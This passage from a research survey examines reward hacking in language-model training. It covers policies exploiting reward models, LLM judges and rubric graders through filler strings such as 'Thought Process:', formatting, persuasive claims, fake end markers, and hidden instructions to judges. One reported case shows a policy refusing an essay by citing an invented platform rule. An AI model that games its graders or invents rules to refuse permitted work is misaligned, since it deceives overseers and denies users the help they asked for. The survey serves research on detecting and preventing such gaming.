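For example, suppose that the chance of a response scoring above x is 1/x³. The initial policy then has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a response that scores above 1,000. If a new policy writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 or more, at a KL of only 0.15. If instead one in every 1,000 of its responses scores above 10,000, the average rises by at least as much, at a KL of 0.02. By concentrating on ever rarer and larger errors,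 a policy can reach any average score while staying very close to the initial policy in KL. True quality then barely changes, as long as it isn't heavy-tailed too. If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x), each of these changes would require a KL of about 10.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. It requires scores that can grow extremely large, but no assumption about how errors relate to true quality. The reassuring counterpart, that true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, needs much stronger assumptions. Errors and true quality must be independent and both light-tailed, and true quality must have no upper limit.

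Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model scored exceptionally highly. Using the best example in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02, so this kind of exploit wasn't worthwhile. A more powerful search might find better ones.

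Light-tailed errors can still lead to overoptimization if they depend on a response's quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened in Gao and colleagues' experiment. They give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes large random errors on average ones. The highest scores then go to average responses with lucky errors. Selecting hard enough for a high score therefore gives responses no better than the initial policy's, even though the errors are light-tailed and average to zero.

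### What policies learn to exploit

Policies often exploit features that accompany good answers but are easier to produce. Wang and colleagues list wordiness, agreement with the user, exaggerated politeness, an authoritative tone and formatting. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. A policy can also become too cautious and refuse harmless requests, a behaviour that Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) study in *IR3*.

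Training usually changes style and content together, so it is hard to tell how much of a higher score comes from style. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, separated the two by having a language model reword a trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training and fell to 0.472 after the rewording, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained, but it can't have come mostly from correct reasoning, because the policy's accuracy never rose above 4% in training.

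### Process reward models

The reward models in that experiment were process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the whole response. In principle, the policy can learn from these scores which steps were good or bad. Tiwari and colleagues tested two families of these models, Skywork and Qwen, and concluded that they detect fluency more than they verify reasoning.

Their tests on fixed solutions only partly support this conclusion. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the average score by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered Qwen's score by 0.85. A pure fluency detector would produce the opposite results. But adding an unfounded assumption lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15, and deleting the question lowered Qwen's by only 0.07.

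The evidence that reward models can favor fluency is stronger when something optimizes the score. The researchers used an automated search to find 100 tokens that would raise the smaller Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions. They were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Adding them to eight flawed solutions that the search hadn't used raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method had little effect on the larger Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model.

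Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems. With the smaller Skywork model as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model detects the first wrong step in a solution, and this sentence doesn't contain one.

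AIME problems are extremely hard for such a small policy, so it had very few correct solutions to learn from. Wu and Tang's experiments with test tampering suggest that this shortage makes gaming more likely. A stronger policy might have improved its accuracy before it found the exploits, but the Qwen model would still give the empty sentence full marks.

The training results also show the limits of testing a reward model on fixed text. Rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed their scores, but rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered them by 0.17. The reward model may explain part of the difference, since the first test used the larger Skywork model and the second used the smaller one. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes these models as especially vulnerable to wordy, empty steps, but in Tiwari and colleagues' tests, extra words slightly lowered the score.

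The labels may be partly responsible for these weaknesses. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the training data contain disproportionately many steps labelled correct, so models trained on them give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps.

### Repairs and their limits

The simplest fix is to stop training when quality peaks, but the reward model's score doesn't show when that happens. Developers need a reference evaluator, such as regular human comparisons, to see that quality has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same KL, so a run with a small policy might help predict the peak for a larger one, but two sizes aren't much evidence. Early stopping also only avoids the losses after the peak and can't raise the peak itself.

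Capping the reward prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues describe, because no single response can then earn an enormous score. But it doesn't prevent ordinary gaming. The Qwen model's scores can't exceed 1, and the policy earned a 1 with an empty sentence. A cap can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses with a capped reward.

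Fresh preference data addresses the cause more directly. Developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of splitting a distance d into k rounds:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 7.4 gains nothing, while four rounds covering the same distance gain about 5.1. The 5.1 figure is optimistic because it is calculated with the same α and β in every round and with a total distance equal to the sum of the rounds' distances.

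In practice, the benefits run out sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round, but for most methods the improvements diminished after the third, and no method had eliminated overoptimization by the end of the fourth. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives, which included averaging the reward models from different rounds. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, so some of this advantage may come from having more data.

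Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

Adversarial training would go further by searching for responses that fool the reward model and training it to score them correctly. Tiwari and colleagues recommend it for process reward models but didn't test it. Their results suggest that making a reward model robust to one kind of search may still leave it open to another. The Qwen model resisted their automated search for misleading tokens, but the policy being trained exploited it within 100 steps.

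Another approach is to identify the features a model has exploited and remove them from the reward. Beigi and colleagues compare a model's responses before and after training to reconstruct the reward it appears to have optimized, then split that reward into separate features. They flag features that contribute unusually strongly to the scores of known gaming examples, and retrain the model with a reward that ignores or penalizes them. They report that this significantly reduced gaming while keeping the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. But someone must first notice the exploit, because the method needs examples of it.

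## What fools a language model used as a judge?

An LLM judge may accept a response that contains almost nothing, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". It may also accept a long, fluent response that is wrong or useless. Retraining the judge largely fixes the first problem, but the defences researchers have tried against the second only partly work.

### Empty answers that pass

A judge can be fooled even when its prompt contains the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it replied to 94% of them with only "Thought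 Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct, so a policy that tried to answer would have needed to be right about 90% of the time to get the same reward. The Qwen process reward model in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment gave full marks to a sentence almost identical to the second reply.

The run's KL penalty (β = 0.01) was too weak to matter. If the starting model would reply with just "Thought Process:" once in a million responses, a model trained to give that reply almost every time would incur a penalty of only about 0.14, against a reward of 1.

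Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each judge saw a question, its reference answer and one of the strings in place of a response, and had to reply yes or no. The questions came from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

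| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one string on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
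| Master-RM-7B, also trained on empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The right-hand column matters more for training because a policy needs only one string that works, though it may not find it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted a blank space on one benchmark of mixed subjects, but accepted it on 57.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems.

The usual way of validating a judge, comparing its grades with those of humans on ordinary responses, would have missed the flaw. On 500 such responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 against 0.90. Yet Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty strings more than four times as often as GPT-4o. Ordinary responses contain few bare colons, so testing a judge on them reveals little about how it handles one.

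Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Removing the question from the prompt makes this harder. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On a benchmark of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge also often needs the question to tell whether two open-ended answers are equivalent, so this fix suits mathematics best.

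Asking the judge to reason before deciding did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues did this five times for each response and took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. The researchers sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini write solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually announces a plan without solving anything, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to produce the Master-RMs. The smaller one accepted 0.1% of the empty strings, even though none of the ten strings was among the added examples. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B without the training, so it hadn't simply become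 stricter.

Ordinary training as a judge accounts for most of this improvement. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 responses, without the added sentences, and it accepted only 1.1% of the strings. The added sentences mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests used a fixed list of strings, and later automated searches, such as the one in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), found many more that flip judges' verdicts.

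### A score that jumped without better answers

Formatting can also fool a judge that has the reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four reward mixtures. In one run, Su trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer. Su also tracked Qwen3-4B's score, again graded by GPT-4o, on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions weren't in the training data.

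The scores stayed at roughly 5% on SimpleQA and 30% on HotpotQA for about 400 steps, then both climbed to about 95% over the next few hundred. None of the other 15 runs had a similar jump. Practice on HotpotQA could hardly have taught the policy the answers to unrelated factual questions, and Su thought such a sudden jump looked more like an exploit than learning.

Su checked the judge by searching the responses for the correct answer or its main words. On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the responses, but the search matched only 6.7%. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%, so the policy hadn't become more accurate. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% and the search matched 16.0%. Su doesn't explain why the judge accepted 31.3% in this check when the training curve had reached about 95%. A text search can also miss a correct answer in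 different words, but in the other SimpleQA runs Su reports, it matched at least as many responses as the judge accepted.

The errors weren't random either. Su ran the judge on the same SimpleQA responses five times, and it accepted 32% to 34% of them each time. The policy had learned a style with headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of its responses included a "Key context" section with made-up information, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

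To test whether formatting alone could raise the score, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to responses without changing the answers. On SimpleQA, this raised the starting model's score from 5.3% to 17.3%. Rewriting by a GPT-5 model raised it to 20.0%, but lowered the trained policy's score from 31.3% to 30.0%. Su concludes that the policy had already found the format that the judge scores highest. This does not fully fit the results, because GPT-4o's rewriting raised the trained policy's score too, to 41.3%. Su also reports no check that the answers stayed the same, and the rewriting models may have added correct ones.

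Su then replaced the judge's long prompt, which had many examples and special rules, with a five-line prompt, and hasn't seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer, because the old one failed in only one of 16 runs. If every run had a one-in-16 chance of failing, there would be about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in another 16 runs.

A long prompt with examples doesn't always lead to gaming. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) adapted its judge prompt from the same SimpleQA evaluation and compared several judges with human graders on 100 responses from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after. No judge accepted an answer that the humans rejected, and the only disagreements were over correct answers that a judge had marked wrong. A rare exploit could easily be absent from a sample of 100, but one as common as Su's would have appeared.

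### Judges of open-ended quality

Many developers now use reasoning models to grade essays, advice and other responses that have no reference answer. These models write a long chain of thought before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against.

Their design resembles that of Gao and colleagues, with a strong judge in place of the gold reward model. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to grade about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. The ordinary judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and were then trained further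 with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

Training against the ordinary judges led to the familiar pattern of overoptimization. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

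With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By Liu and colleagues' standard, training had succeeded.

In one example, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was asked for at least 350 words on habits that a person should change to become successful. It refused, saying that the platform's rules didn't allow it to write essays. It then added a line signalling that the response had ended, a comment that the response had correctly refused and given a clear reason, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers inspected more than 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

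The reference evaluator had the same weakness as the judge in training. Liu and colleagues had seen manipulative responses in early experiments and had already added rules against them to the judges' prompt. They made several further changes aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a judge, in this case GPT-4.1, compares a model's response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Policies based on two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy, so the result depends on the policy as well as the judge.

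Liu and colleagues then trained another Llama policy against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3. Its responses contained false end-of-text markers, repeated self-praise and requirements the user had never stated. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other response for not meeting them.

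Liu and colleagues found that policies got the high scores only when the judges had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning alone, policies fooled those judges but not gpt-oss-120b. Perhaps the judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b acquired some of its weaknesses, so tricks that worked on them also worked on it. But this can't be the full explanation, because the responses also fooled GPT-4.1.

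A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses didn't predict whether it would produce these policies. The ordinary 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8 for agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the larger judge's agreement to 89.7, but policies still gamed it in the ordinary way.

### Why the form of an answer can change the verdict

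In all these cases, the judge reads text written by the model it is grading. A learned reward model does too, but an LLM judge also follows instructions, which are in the same prompt as the response. A response can therefore contain sentences that look like part of the user's request, a platform rule or a finished evaluation.

Small effects of wording can matter in training. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect maths solutions and asked 14 judges to score them from 0 to 5. One sentence claimed that a mathematics expert had validated the solution. Others flattered the judge or said that the method matched ones it had approved before. The claims about past approval had the largest effect. On MATH, they raised Qwen2.5-72B's average score from 3.48 to 3.59.

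That is a small increase, and the 3.48 that incorrect solutions earned without persuasion may be the bigger problem, even if some of them deserved partial credit. But GRPO can turn a small difference into a strong training signal. If seven wrong solutions score 3.48 and an eighth scores 3.59 because of one persuasive sentence, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

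The same weakness appears without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that revised a model's prompt based on how a judge scored the model's explanations. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the system changed the prompt to make the model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them, which raised the score but added no meaning.

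### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

Stronger judges accept fewer empty answers in some comparisons. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, o1 accepted 6.0% of them, while Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6%. But size alone is a poor guide. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low acceptance rates and good accuracy, but acceptance rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reject empty answers more reliably. A modest amount of targeted training nearly eliminated the problem in a small model, so developers don't need to wait for newer judges.

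Fluent wrong answers are harder to deal with. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies with GRPO on GSM8K, using judges that didn't have the correct answers. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and then measured how many wrong answers passed. These are the results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 61% of held-out problems before training:

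| Qwen2.5 judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| 3 billion parameters | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| 7 billion parameters | 22% | 54% | 61% |

Larger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest accepted more than half of the wrong answers by the end of training, and the policy became no more accurate. In a control experiment with the same settings, directly rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the policy could have improved with a better reward.

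The wrong answers looked normal. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. No filter for empty or strange text would catch this error, but a judge given the reference answer could.

The judge's model family mattered as well as size. Wang also calculated the share of initially rejected wrong answers that training had, in effect, turned into accepted ones. With a 0.5B-parameter policy, this share was 37% for the 7B Qwen judge, 67% for an 8B Llama judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo 2 judge. All the judges in this experiment gave a one-word verdict without reasoning. A current frontier model would probably detect an error such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

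Whether better reasoning helps is less clear when there is no calculation to check. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with 8 billion parameters that deceived a reasoning judge with 120 billion. Hwang and colleagues found that larger judges weren't much harder to persuade. Across six benchmarks, appeals to consistency raised the scores given by Qwen2.5-72B by an average of 4.0%, and those given by the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.4%.

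Better prompts can help a judge resist a fixed set of persuasive answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) showed wrong answers with plausible explanations to ten judges that read both images and text. Telling the judges to decide conservatively increased rejections of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased rejections by 13%. But the effects varied widely, with the conservative instruction raising one judge's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowering another's by 1.0. Unlike fixed answers, a policy in training can also adapt to the new prompt.

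Another approach is to give the judge an opposing argument. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models learn to debate an answer before the judge decides. On maths problems, the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it normally declined. With debate, accuracy took longer to peak, and the peak was only slightly higher.

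## Does grading against a written rubric make a judge harder to game?

A rubric helps a judge notice what a response lacks, and policies trained against good rubrics often do better than those trained against a judge's overall impression. But policies game rubrics too. They learn to write responses that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion, and they neglect qualities that no criterion covers.

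### How a rubric becomes a reward

Once the judge has marked a response against the rubric's weighted criteria, a formula turns the marks into a score between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Criteria for undesirable traits have negative weights, but the formula ignores the minus sign. The small rubric below is adapted from an example in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The question describes a girl with chills, double vision and pain near the eye, who probably has cavernous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot behind the eyes. The response names the condition and calls it an emergency, but recommends only "further tests".

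| Criterion | Weight | Points with correct marks | Points with one wrong mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names cavernous sinus thrombosis | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Calls it a medical emergency | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recommends urgent imaging to confirm it | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

In the last column, the judge has counted "further tests" as urgent imaging, so GRPO would reinforce the response more than it deserves.

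### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often policies benefit from such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, in another.

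A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference evaluator and had no influence on training, whereas in *Judging the Judges* (2026) a group of judges supplies the reward. On responses from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers graded responses to 300 test prompts and calculated the exploitation rate:

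exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but marked it as unmet 25 steps earlier. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and all three panel members reject criteria that make up 4 of that 10, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because one panel member's approval is enough to clear a criterion.

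With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medical runs with the weak grader, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rate can rise without the policy getting worse, if the policy has run out of real improvements while the grader keeps making mistakes. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, so training against even a weak grader improved the policy.

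The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The exploitation rates for the strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, gpt-oss-120b and the panel members scored about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in gpt-oss-120b's runs may therefore have been correct.

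### Three kinds of marking error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had language models describe and sort the causes:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion. For example, it listed two symptoms when the criterion required at least three.
- In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something that the response had only implied or had left out.
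- In 29.4%, the grader matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or a mention of the general topic. Counting "further tests" as urgent imaging is an error of this kind.

The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in rubric grading. But both graders are OpenAI models, so the similarity may instead come from weaknesses they share.

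Stricter instructions are unlikely to be enough, because the grading prompt already told the graders to give credit only if a response met every part of a criterion. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might work better, but it would mainly address the first kind of error.

Rubrics also don't stop a judge from obeying instructions hidden in the response. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time.

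A rubric also doesn't cancel out a judge's other biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to the rubric score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The researchers created these biases themselves, so the experiment shows how much harm a bias can do, but not how common such biases are.

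### What the rubric leaves out

A policy can also game a rubric that the grader applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

| Quality, scored from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
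|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria about what to include that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about what to avoid that they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

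Suppose a second response in the worked example recommends urgent imaging but makes a false claim. With all four criteria, it scores 0.8, the same as the first response, which is accurate. Without the criterion on false claims, the second response scores 1.0 and the first scores 6/8, or 0.75. Whoever writes a rubric can't list every way an answer might mislead, though it is easy to list the facts an answer should include.

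Mahmoud and colleagues found only correlations to support this explanation. As responses to a prompt satisfied more of the content criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims did not rise.

The comparison probably overstates the damage, because the judges without the rubric still had instructions to consider conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained policy's responses closely matched that description of a long list. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall score fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the medical test prompts. No human compared the responses.

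In both subjects, the policy trained with the strong grader still lost less than half as much overall quality as the one trained with the weak grader. But even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained with the strong grader, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model.

### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy sees a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten responses. The researchers then calculate how likely the policy is to write those same responses with and without the rubric in front of it:

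gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.1 means that a typical token is about 10% less likely without the rubric. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. When the gap stops narrowing, training has probably stopped helping.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score could not be used to find that peak, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping according to the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping according to the training score. Good timing therefore gained little in these runs, and with only one run per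 setting, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The gap also doesn't measure anything a rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of the medical run, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Rubrics compared with other graders

The best evidence for rubrics comes from comparing trained models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The model scored 23.9% when trained on the judge's overall score from 1 to 10, and 32.0% when the judge was given a model-written rubric. When a reference answer was available, the model scored 31.7% with the overall score and 35.9% with a rubric written from the reference answer.

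HealthBench uses rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on them. But in a separate experiment, rubric training improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, by up to 7% relative to training on the overall score. Because that test is multiple-choice, the gain can't come from learning to satisfy a rubric grader. Gunjal and colleagues didn't track whether quality peaked and then fell, so their results show that policies learn more from rubrics but don't show whether rubrics are harder to game.

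The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that splitting a score into separate criteria is enough by itself to resist gaming. Other results suggest that the content of the criteria matters more than the splitting. The best policies in *Rubrics as Rewards* came from a judge that read the rubric and then gave one overall score, without using a formula to combine the criteria.

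*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested judges with and without written criteria on a fixed set of reports. Without criteria, judges passed 75% to 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. With six hand-written checks, they caught every flaw and passed about 96% of correct reports, whether they marked the checks one by one or read them as a paragraph. With twelve checks written by a model, they also caught every flaw, but they passed only about 4% of correct reports when they used the checks as a checklist, which would have penalized nearly all good work if used as a training reward.

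A good rubric can make up for a weaker judge, at least on fixed answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small judges grade about as well as large ones when they have a full rubric. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded with rubrics and the policies still learned to exploit it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared rubrics with a learned reward model. They used GPT-4.1's preferences to train the reward model, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics. These are the results for medical policies, with GPT-4.1 judging the win rate against Qwen3-8B:

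| Training reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward model (by win rate) | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined rubrics | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Rubrics were therefore better only after refinement, which focused on telling excellent responses apart. Mistakes about the best responses matter most because, with a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If β is 0.1, a response that scores 1.0 gets a factor 2.7 times as large as one that scores 0.9, and 148 times as large as one that scores 0.5.

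In the example of the girl with double vision, two strong responses each scored 18 out of 20 on the full initial rubric. GPT-4.1 compared them and added a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one of them recommended. After this and other changes, the responses scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while refined rubrics delayed the decline until much later. This is direct evidence that better rubrics are harder to game, but weaker evidence that rubrics beat reward models, because the refined rubrics drew on responses from 16 frontier models, while the reward model learned from only a few thousand pairs.

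*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found a similar advantage on some tests. Checklists were the only reward that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks, although one reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The policy learned from a fixed set of ranked responses, so it had little chance to find flaws in the grader. Programs also helped grade some checklist items, which may explain part of the advantage.

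### Making rubrics harder to exploit

In early experiments for the checklist paper, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added one heavily weighted requirement to every checklist, that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information, and in a suitable tone. A requirement like this targets the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues later observed.

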